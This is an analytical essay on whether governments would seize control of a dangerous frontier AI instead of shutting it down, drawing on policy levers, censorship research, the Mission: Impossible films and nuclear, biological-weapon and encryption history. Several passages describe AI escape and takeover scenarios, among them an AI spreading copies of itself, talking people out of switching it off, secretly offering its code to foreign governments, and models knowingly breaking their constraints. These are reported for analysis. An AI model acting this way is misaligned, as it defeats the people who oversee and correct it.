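# Would governments capture a dangerous AI instead of shutting it down? State control of frontier AI, information and political power

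## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments are interested in frontier AI for military, economic and administrative reasons, and because it may be dangerous.

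What would a government do with a system that was dangerous enough to frighten it? One common assumption is that it would shut the system down. Some writers argue instead that it would try to take control of the system for its own advantage, an idea that the Mission: Impossible films made vivid, and that a state holding such a system could decide what people see, say and believe. The argument joins four claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

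- Motive: a government facing a dangerous AI would want to keep it.
- Access: the government could get hold of it.
- Obedience: the government could make the AI do as officials instruct.
- Power: control of the AI would give the government power over information, and through information over politics.

The full argument requires all four claims to be true. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 24% chance. That is still a high probability for an outcome of this kind. But good evidence for one claim, such as the long record of states wanting powerful weapons, does little to support the others.

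Much of the disagreement about motive arises because "dangerous" can mean two things. An AI may be dangerous because it obeys users who want to do harm, such as breaking into power grids. A government has obvious reasons to want such an AI, for both defence and attack. An AI may also be dangerous because of loss of control, meaning that it acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. Such a system threatens its holder too, so a government that understood this would have little to gain from keeping it. A government might still want to keep it if officials misjudge what they have, believe they can fix it, or fear that a rival will keep a similar system running. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay from the AI policy group Convergence Analysis, emphasises rivalry, predicting that the US will not slow frontier development without an international agreement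 that includes China, even if the result is a worse arms race.

Access to a trained model depends partly on who holds its model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computer chips can run the model and alter it. A state could demand a copy. It could also leave the weights where they are and decide who may log in to the developer's service, which would give it considerable control with much less effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. After that, a state can no longer hold the model exclusively or shut it down for everyone.

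Developers give their models safeguards, which are training and filters that make a model refuse or block certain requests. A government that wanted an obedient AI might want these removed for its own users. It would also need to rule out a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, built into an AI, to serve one person or group. The AI could secretly serve a company's chief executive, a foreign spy, or someone inside the government. In the last case, the state would have formal but not actual control of the AI.

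### Telling capture from shutdown, regulation and use

Capture means a government gaining effective control over what a powerful AI does, or who may use it, and using that control for its own advantage. Shutdown means ending a system's operation for everyone, including the government. It would be a shutdown if officials ordered every data centre running a model to stop, and the army and the intelligence services deleted their copies too. If the public lost access but the intelligence services kept using the model against the government's rivals, that would be capture, even though ordinary users would find the model unavailable in both cases.

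Ordinary regulation sets conditions for a developer without putting the state in charge of the model. In 2023, for example, the Biden administration ordered companies to report how they trained their most powerful models, who held the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the indefinite duration of that duty as historically unusual, but companies only had to provide information, and officials did not choose what any model would answer. Ordinary government use involves even less state control. When a tax office buys chatbot subscriptions to summarise letters, it gets the same terms as any other customer.

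Motives are hard to observe, so it is better to look at whether a government exempts itself from its own restrictions. Capture would be more likely if officials kept their own access while cutting off others, demanded the removal of safeguards for their own purposes, hid the terms from courts and legislators, or held on to the system after the stated danger had passed. Evidence against capture would include a restriction that binds the government's own agencies, a court able to overturn it, or officials giving up a useful capability because they thought it unsafe. A restriction that applies only to foreigners is weak evidence either way.

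"Its own advantage" is also ambiguous. It could mean an advantage over domestic opponents, which directly supports the claim about political power, or over a foreign army, which supports that claim only if officials later use the same tools on their own population.

### The levers a state has

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes state control as a continuum involving custody, release, access and final decision rights, with the seizure of a company at the far end. Five policy tools cover most of that range.

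Nationalisation, the most visible form of state control, means a state taking ownership or direct command of a company or its technology. *Soft Nationalization* gives reasons to think a full takeover unlikely in the US: several leading developers belong to corporations worth more than a trillion dollars each, their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business, and the legal and political resistance would be enormous. One reader objected that these obstacles would stop a mildly worried government, but that a very worried one would find a way around them. The objection seems right but incomplete. A reply in the comments on *Soft Nationalization* was that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as over weapons development and China's access to the technology. A state could also own AI companies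 without capturing the technology. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the makers of ChatGPT and Claude into public agencies that produce AI as a public good, with oversight from Congress, which would avoid capture if the oversight worked.

Legal compulsion means ordering a company to do something. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. It lets the President require companies to prioritise certain contracts and, on its face, also lets the President allocate materials and facilities. LawAI thinks it unlikely that officials could use the act to steer scarce chips towards developers that meet government conditions. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the act to speed up the supply of goods such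 as masks and ventilators. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the act as a bundle of separate powers, some of them narrow, and not the general licence to take over industry that it is popularly believed to be.

A large buyer such as the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) can use contracts to make its purchases depend on how a model behaves. It can also punish a supplier by designating it a supply chain risk. This designation is a US finding that the supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from certain government work.

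Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. LawAI concludes that a comprehensive American scheme would almost certainly require new legislation.

The remaining form of control is restricting other people's access. An export control requires a government licence before anyone gives a technology to foreigners. American rules define "export" so broadly that showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the US can count. They generally exempt published software, however, so they restrict closed models much more effectively than open ones. A state can also ban models at home, leaving its citizens with only the approved ones.

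Most of these are everyday equipment of government. Seeing one in use is not yet evidence of capture.

### Where someone can shape a model's answers

A state that has some power over a developer can apply it in four places. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare them while arguing that the techniques developers use to make models safe work equally well for censorship. For example, a method that stops a model from giving bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

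| Point of influence | What it takes | Ease of change | Depth of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: the text from which a model first learns | Access to the whole training process and very large computing resources | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Later training: examples, ratings and written principles that shape its conduct | Access to the weights and moderate to high computing resources | Moderate | Persistent, though further training can undo it |
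| Standing instructions: hidden text, or a "system prompt", placed before each conversation | Access to the running service and almost no computing | Easy | Superficial |
| Output filters: separate programs that block or replace answers | Access to the running service and moderate resources to build the filter | Easy | Superficial |

The easy methods are also crude. In 2025 Elon Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. According to Ball and Hackemann, the changes apparently came through the system prompt, and some of them, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. A government ministry using the same method would run the same risk.

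Training data is the hardest point to influence from inside a company, but a state can affect it from outside by controlling what its press publishes. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues took an open model, Llama-2-13b, and trained it further on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. With as few as 6,400 documents, the altered model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked about Chinese politics in Chinese. They also compared 37 countries and found that models answered more favourably about a government in the language of a country with little press freedom. That comparison shows only a correlation, so the causal evidence comes from the training experiment. Together, the results weaken the link between capture and information control, because a government can tilt the answers of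 a foreign company's model without any control over the company.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Information control means shaping what a population can find out, say or believe, through surveillance, censorship or propaganda. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies the Chinese internet, divides censorship into three kinds: fear, which threatens punishment; friction, which makes information harder to reach or spread; and flooding, which distracts from information or dilutes it. Tech Policy Press' *How Cyberattacks Became a Censorship Tool* applies these categories to Venezuela, where attackers overload news sites until the pages won't load.

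In China the authorities have aimed fear mostly at prominent people, such as journalists and activists, and rarely at ordinary users. One reason is that fear can backfire. In Chen's (2020) interview *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts explained that people must know what is forbidden before a threat can deter them, that they resent the threat, and that a frightened public stops reporting grievances the government would like to hear about. Another reason is the labour required. When Roberts began the research, keywords flagged suspect posts and human censors removed them by hand. By 2020 the messaging service WeChat could automatically block images that matched a database of banned ones. A capable AI could read everyone's messages for meaning, including hints and jokes that match no list. Officials could then threaten ordinary people as precisely as they now threaten editors. However, people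 would still resent the threats, and they would write less if they knew that a machine read everything.

Friction is the censorship method that most Chinese citizens encounter. The Great Firewall blocks selected foreign websites, but people can get around it with a virtual private network, or VPN, for a little money and effort. Surveys that Roberts cites found that only around 3–5% of urban residents used one, and about half of internet users did not know the Firewall existed. Human labour has limited this method too. Roberts's book *Censored* reports that posts written on a Friday last longer than others because fewer censors work at weekends.

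A capable AI adds to friction by answering selectively. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates hard censorship, where a model openly refuses a topic, from soft censorship, where it silently leaves out a point of view. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) adds vague or evasive answers. A refusal alerts the user, but a smooth answer gives no sign that something is missing. The user can find the missing information only by asking elsewhere, which is the kind of small effort that Roberts finds most people do not make.

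People do make the effort to evade censorship in emergencies, or when a government suddenly takes away something they are used to. The abrupt blocking of Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests led to what Roberts believes were millions of VPN downloads in mainland China, and the new users went on to visit Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) conclude more generally that a sudden block teaches people to evade censorship. A government that introduced its filters gradually would be less likely to provoke this response.

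Flooding depended on large numbers of people writing posts. Roberts and two colleagues estimated that government workers in China were producing about 448 million distracting social media posts a year. A language model could write as many with a small fraction of the labour, and tailor each one to its reader. But the Chinese posts mostly praised the government or changed the subject, to keep arguments from starting. Persuasive text at scale would instead try to change minds directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI-generated content can match human writing at changing people's beliefs in experiments, and that real-world use for manipulation exists but is not yet widespread.

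Descriptions of these methods make their political effects sound more certain than they are. Roberts measured what people read, and told Chen that the research could not show much about how censorship affects opinion or action, which is very difficult to assess. She pointed to two studies by others, one of a changed school curriculum and one of people who received a VPN. Both found an effect on political views.

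## Mission: Impossible and the argument that everyone would want control

*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) are American spy films in which governments compete for a rogue AI called the Entity. US intelligence built it as a cyberweapon and planted it on a new Russian submarine to test whether it could sabotage the vessel. The AI tricked the crew into sinking themselves with their own torpedo, then escaped onto the internet. Its original source code remains in the wreck, in a chamber that opens with a two-part key. The characters believe that whoever has the code can destroy the Entity or control it.

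The Entity's power is mainly over information. Quartz's article on the first film noted that it can alter live video, imitate voices and break identity codes, even those that use fingerprints. According to SlashFilm's *With Dead Reckoning, The Mission: Impossible Series Has Gone Full Science Fiction*, the CIA wanted the original program to take control of rival countries' systems and feed them false information.

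Several American officials want the Entity for themselves. The director of the CIA tries to buy the key. The director of national intelligence, Denlinger, offers the Entity a partnership, but its human agent immediately kills him. Denlinger had planned to use the Entity to overthrow the US government and rule the world, according to Looper's *Mission: Impossible 7 – Who Is 'The Entity'?*. The hero, Ethan Hunt, works for a fictional US agency and wants to destroy the Entity because he thinks nobody should have that kind of power.

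In the sequel, the Entity is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals. The US president first orders Hunt to hand over the key, then lets him pursue the Entity despite the CIA director's objections. Hunt's team traps it in a portable drive. According to ComingSoon's *Mission: Impossible 8 Ending*, Hunt neither kills nor controls it. This is a shutdown because the Entity no longer operates for anyone, but it lasts only as long as nobody reconnects the drive.

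The films show much less about how power over information becomes power over a population. Engadget's *Mission: Impossible should never have gone full sci-fi* complains that audiences hear the Entity can reshape the idea of truth but never see how that affects people around the world.

### The president at Camp David

The Associated Press reported on 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed an executive order on AI, that he had watched the first film one weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The report, Boak and O'Brien's *Biden signing new AI order* (2023), relies on Bruce Reed, a deputy White House chief of staff who watched the film with Biden. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

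Reed was describing Biden's worries and did not say that the film led to the order. Boak and O'Brien give more space to other influences, including fake images of Biden and his dog, software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech, and months of meetings with scientists, executives and campaigners. The dates also suggest that the film was not the cause. It opened in the United States on 12 July 2023. Nine days later, the White House announced in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), that it was already developing an executive order. Biden had met the heads of four AI companies in May.

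Two days after the Associated Press report, Fortune (2023) made a stronger claim, writing that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Popverse was more careful, noting that the date of the viewing was unclear and that Biden's concern came first.

The anecdote is weak evidence for either side of the argument about capture. Biden's order was ordinary regulation, but he had no rogue AI to capture, so the order does not show what he would have done with one.

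### Mowshowitz's argument

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, used the film to attack the assumption that humanity would unite against a hostile AI, as it does behind John Connor in the Terminator films. The argument in Mowshowitz's *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Part 1 AI Takeaways* (2023) has four premises:

1. People do not unite against the threat. Nobody in the film proposes that governments work together to kill the Entity, or even suggests shutting down the internet.
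2. They see a tactical advantage first. While the Entity is loose and attacking systems everywhere, intelligence agencies notice that this sometimes helps their own operations.
3. They ignore warnings. An early version sinks a submarine against instructions, and the people responsible carry on.
4. Once the danger is undeniable, they seek control. Almost everyone who learns of the threat wants the key in order to use the Entity.

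The conclusion is that people should be somewhat less confident about AI if their confidence depends on governments uniting to contain it. The sequel weakens the fourth premise a little, since the president ends up backing Hunt.

Mowshowitz adds that the plan to control the Entity is "obvious nonsense". The Entity rewrites its own code, has spread across the internet and predicts its opponents' moves. An old copy of its code in a sunken submarine should not give anyone power over the current version. Hardly anyone in the film asks whether the plan could work.

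Readers of the post disagreed about this. One argued that an AI which rewrites itself would want its successors to keep its goals, since otherwise the rewriting would not serve them. If its makers built it to collect paperclips unless someone emails it a photo of a juggling octopus, each new version should inherit that exception, and a person who read the original code could find and use it. Another replied that the AI might not value every feature of its behaviour, so it could examine itself and drop the octopus exception while keeping the paperclip goal. A third thought that designers could in principle prove mathematically which features would survive, but that current training methods give no such guarantee. The key is therefore conceivable, but it would work only if the Entity's makers had solved a hard problem in advance, and they had already lost control of a much weaker version.

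The four premises support the claim that governments would want to keep a dangerous AI, but the point about the plan contradicts the claim that it would obey them. If Mowshowitz is right on both, governments would try to capture a superintelligent AI and fail, and none of them would use it to decide what people believe.

### How much a film can prove

A thriller needs rivals and a chase, so the plot would not have worked if the governments had agreed at the start to destroy the Entity. The choice of an AI as villain was also partly due to chance, because the film-makers came up with the Entity only after an actor dropped out over a scheduling conflict. Humanity uniting behind John Connor comes from films too, so fiction has examples for both sides.

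Mowshowitz anticipates the objection that he is relying on fictional evidence. He answers that the real evidence is how the writers chose to tell the story and how audiences reacted. Audiences accepted that governments would grab for control, and "approximately no one" noticed anything wrong. That is partly true. Quartz found it unsurprising that governments wanted to possess the Entity. In the Taipei Times, Lee Ya-ching, a professor of marketing communication, described superpowers racing for the key while only Hunt's crew wanted to destroy the AI. SlashFilm made a similar observation. These commentators noticed the race for control, but none of them discussed whether the key could work. Audiences also accept rubber masks that let Hunt pass for anyone, so their acceptance of a plot doesn't show that it is realistic. Their reactions are evidence of what people expect from governments, but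 fall short of evidence of what governments do.

### An illustrative calculation

A government that seeks control of a rogue AI is not necessarily stupid or greedy. The example below uses illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones. The government can either capture the AI or destroy it.

If it captures the AI, it gains a benefit V, unless it loses control. Loss of control has probability p and costs L. If it destroys the AI, there is still a probability q that a rival captures a copy. The rival may keep control, which costs the first government R, or lose control, also with probability p, which costs L. The expected values are:

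- Capturing: (1 − p)V − pL
- Destroying: −q[(1 − p)R + pL]

Capturing looks better when its expected value is higher, which happens when

p < (V + qR) / (V + qR + L(1 − q))

Let V be 10, R be 20 and L be 1,000, so losing control is a hundred times as bad as the prize is good. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a government that wants nothing from the AI (V = 0).

| Chance that a rival captures the AI anyway (q) | Capture looks better if the chance of losing control is below | The same threshold if V = 0 |
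|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 15% |

A government with no rival should accept almost no risk. If a rival is very likely to get the AI, the government should capture the AI even if it sees a one-in-five chance of losing control, because destroying its own copy would probably not prevent the catastrophe. Most of this effect comes from fear of the rival (last column), so a seizure would be poor evidence that a government wanted the AI for its own advantage.

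*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a similar example about building an AI. The United States is about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of it. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China builds it, and they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one. A state that cares above all about its own survival would go ahead. The formula gives the same answer because, with V at zero and R equal to L, the threshold is q, which is 20% here, and the 10% risk is below it.

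The calculation leaves out several things, including how careful the rival would be. If officials think a rival would lose control half the time (q = 0.5), the risk they should accept for themselves rises from 4% to 26%. For a bigger prize alone to raise it that far, V would have to grow from 10 to about 168. Governments often believe that their own people are more competent than the enemy's, so distrust of the rival's competence may matter more than ambition.

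Destroying the AI may also do a lot of damage. According to the BFI's review of *The Final Reckoning*, Hunt would gladly destroy the Entity and the internet with it. If destroying the AI caused a loss of 100 in the example, the threshold with no rival would rise from 1% to 11%. Governments may have a third option, such as isolating the AI without using it, as Hunt does.

The danger also grows with the size of the prize. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to overwhelm the armed forces of a great power could also overwhelm the state that built it, so L grows with V. Such an advantage would also require capabilities to improve very fast, or rivals would catch up. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop methods of control, so p grows as well. Raising V in the formula without also raising L and p therefore makes capture look better than it is.

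Finally, a government is made up of many people, whose interests can conflict. Denlinger stood to gain power over his own country, and almost everyone else in it would have lost by it.

### Whether a captor would have anything to gain

If nobody could control the AI, a government would gain nothing by capturing it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare people trying to control a determined superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult. The AI could spread copies of itself, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or talk people out of switching it off. They think the only chance to stop it would come before it became superintelligent.

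The physicist Anthony Aguirre reaches a similar view in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which names autonomy, generality and intelligence as the three properties that together make an AI more than a tool. A system with only one or two of them still depends on people in some way. It might be highly capable but narrow, or general but in need of constant supervision. A system that combined all three at or above the highest human level could replace people altogether. A later essay, *Control Inversion*, warns in its subtitle that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

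This objection is persuasive for superintelligence, but it restrains governments only if officials believe it. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers without concrete evidence will tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that leaders will demand AI that serves their own interests. Officials who doubt the danger would see a large V and a small p, as in the film. Experts could not easily correct them, because they disagree with one another. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. An official who wants to go ahead could therefore find a respectable estimate to justify doing so.

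The AI might also encourage governments to keep it. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped AI could send copies of its code to foreign governments, with instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. It would pick governments with little to lose. This would raise q in the calculation for everyone else, giving a government that had intended to destroy its copy a new reason to keep it.

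The objection is also much weaker for less capable systems. An AI that is dangerous because it obeys harmful instructions may obey its captor too. Rendall and colleagues point out that some current systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, so p is above zero even for less capable systems. But a government could reasonably judge it low enough to accept. Capture therefore makes most sense for AI that is powerful but still controllable. A state could acquire such a system and later lose control of it as its engineers made it more capable.

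### Whether a shared danger would unite governments

The premise that people do not unite is also open to challenge. States have sometimes given up dangerous weapons together, and a threat to everyone gives each government a selfish reason to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman make this argument with game theory, describing the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a state whenever the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine.

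In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. That would be true here if a state that raced alone got 12 instead of 2. The disagreement is therefore about whether winning the race is worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman think it is not, because the winner would still risk war and losing control of the AI, and would face a dangerous concentration of power at home.

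Cooperation would also change the calculation about whether to capture the AI. If a government puts its chance of losing control at 10%, it should capture the AI if q is 0.9 and destroy it if q is 0.5. A credible agreement that lowered q could therefore change the government's decision even if its leaders remained just as ambitious.

But the agreement would have to be credible, which is harder to achieve with a rogue AI that already exists than with a race to build one. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could detect a superintelligence project because it would be so different from civilian uses of AI. A stolen copy could be far easier to hide. In the film, the entire Entity fits on a drive that Hunt can carry away, and no rival government could be sure that he had the only copy.

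## Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and encryption: what states did before

Governments' treatment of earlier dangerous technologies is evidence of their motives. The United States kept the atomic bomb and made knowledge of it secret by law. It later gave up biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly built more. The US government also sought access to private communications, failing with the Clipper chip but later succeeding through the big internet companies.

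### A state monopoly on atomic energy

The US government already owned the atomic bomb when the Second World War ended, because the Army had run the Manhattan Project, which built it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* then transferred control of the technology to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission became the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough fissionable material for a bomb, and of all such material in the country. Private owners received compensation. The Act also revoked patents on atomic weapons and made it a crime to build such weapons without authorisation. The Commission could build them if the president consented at least once a year.

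This was capture, because the government exempted itself from its own ban and kept the weapons for military advantage. It faced some checks, since the Senate had to confirm the five commissioners and Congress could change the law.

The Act also created a category of secret knowledge called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Anyone who passed on such data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that restricted data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone produces it, without any official decision. This applies even to people who have never worked for the government, so a private physicist could in principle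 make a discovery and then have no right to keep the notes.

Officials mostly enforced nuclear secrecy by asking people to comply. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges after a similar request. Quist found only one case in which the government went to court against a private party that refused. In 1979 it won an injunction to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case when much the same information appeared elsewhere.

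The secrecy had a real security purpose, and scientists started it themselves. In 1940, when physicists in the US were worried about a German bomb, an admiral told them to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, because the government would do nothing. They withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

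The restricted data rules controlled information about physics and engineering and left Americans free to argue about politics, but they also affected what American leaders knew. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, won arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the secret evidence. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and President Truman got his belief in a long American monopoly directly from him. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans.

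Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 so that private companies could develop nuclear power. The government kept its monopoly on the weapons.

### The offer to give up the bomb

While Congress was writing the Act, the United States was offering to give up the bomb. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. His speech, which appears in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working, countries would stop making bombs and dispose of those they had. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Baruch argued there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have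 a bomb within 12 months.

The two sides disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey of its resources before the Americans gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the plan partway through and lost little. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, with the Security Council veto left in place. As Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, the Americans feared that without robust verification the Soviet Union could go on developing a bomb in secret.

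A better sequence of steps would probably not have produced an agreement. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any inclination to change its position in the following six months. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted freedom to pursue its own policies without outside control. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. On the American side, Groves told Congress that if atomic weapons were going to exist, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the American lead to last for decades.

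In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

This episode is the strongest historical support for the claim that governments keep dangerous technologies. The American and Soviet governments both knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, and both chose to have it. But fear of each other could explain that choice just as well as ambition, as in the calculation about the rogue AI. Some powerful Americans also took international control seriously. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, recommended in September 1945 that the United States agree to share peaceful atomic technology and not to use the bomb if the Soviet Union refrained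 from building its own. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

States did later agree on limits on nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. The treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so it mainly restrained other countries.

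### Why one state gave up biological weapons and another hid them

By the 1960s the United States had an arsenal of biological weapons. The National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* lists two lethal bacteria (the causes of anthrax and tularemia), three agents meant to incapacitate people and two fungi that kill crops. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would destroy its stocks, never use such weapons and limit its research to defence. His stated reason was the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

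The decision followed a six-month review by every relevant agency, which found that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Nixon wrote in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969, Public Papers of the Presidents) that no one had carried out such a review for over 15 years. Living agents also had a limited shelf life, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

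*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes the idea that the weapons were useless. Secret American field trials had shown that they could kill huge numbers of people. On this account, a cheap "poor man's atomic bomb" could offset the American nuclear arsenal, so Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that biological weapons were not worth the effort. The government was also under heavy criticism for using toxic herbicides in Vietnam. These explanations are compatible. A weapon can be very deadly and still add little to an arsenal of hydrogen bombs, and the country with that arsenal has the most to lose if a cheap substitute spreads.

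In terms of the earlier calculation, the benefit to the United States of keeping biological weapons (V) was close to zero. The harm from a rival keeping them (R) was also close to zero, because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Under those conditions, giving them up makes sense even if the rival will probably keep its own. This may be why Nixon could act alone, without waiting for a treaty or a way to check what the Soviet Union did.

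The renunciation bound the government's own agencies, which counts against capture, but enforcement was imperfect. In 1975 a Senate inquiry found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison that it should have destroyed.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the American decision into an international ban on developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

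Soviet motives are less well documented than American ones. Former participants have said that officials assumed the Americans were cheating too, and that leading biologists promoted the weapons partly to win funding for their field. Verification was also very difficult, because equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can grow them for weapons. A ban without inspections holds back only states that have decided they do not need the weapon, so the Soviet Union could benefit from American disarmament while facing few consequences for breaking the ban itself.

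In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government continued its biological weapons programme. This supports Mowshowitz's premise that people responsible for a dangerous system ignore warnings, but an accident that killed dozens is much weaker evidence about how a government would respond to a threat to its own survival.

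### A key to every call, and a request to nine companies

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed putting a government-designed chip, called Clipper, in telephones. Encryption was becoming cheap, and police and intelligence agencies feared that they would no longer be able to listen to calls. Clipper would encrypt a call strongly against everyone except the government, in three steps:

1. Each chip had its own built-in key. The government split a copy of that key into two halves and gave them to two different agencies, both in the executive branch.
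2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, which it had encrypted with its built-in key.
3. Officials with legal authority to tap the call could obtain both halves, rebuild the chip's key and use it to unlock the key for the call.

The government made use of Clipper voluntary. It hoped that its own purchases would make the chip a standard, and that favourable export rules would attract manufacturers. It used separate systems for its classified communications.

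Clipper had effectively failed by 1996, for both commercial and technical reasons. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone to which the US government held the key. Civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry objected, and four in five Americans polled in early 1994 opposed the chip. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round it. The receiving chip verified the block of data with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then communicate with strong encryption that the government could not unlock. This was too slow for most phone calls but practical for email. People could also use encryption software such as PGP, which a single programmer had released free in 1991.

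The PRISM programme was much more successful. It began in 2007 and covered nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, disclosed it to newspapers in June 2013. Official accounts later said that the government gave a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company had to hand over the messages sent to and from it. Early reports had suggested broader access, directly to the companies' servers, which the companies denied. The targets were foreigners outside the United States, but the agency also collected messages that Americans sent them. A secret court approved the general rules each year but did not review individual targets.

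The companies had little choice. Yahoo challenged the demands in court and lost in 2008, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public did not know about the case at the time.

PRISM let the government collect information about people but not control what they read. Surveillance can still discourage people from looking things up. After Snowden's disclosures, visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell. The timing fits Roberts's point that fear deters people only when they know about the threat, although other events may have contributed.

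The programme continued after it was disclosed, and Congress renewed the underlying law in 2018 and 2024. But the disclosure encouraged companies to adopt end-to-end encryption, which prevents them from reading many of their users' messages and therefore from handing them over.

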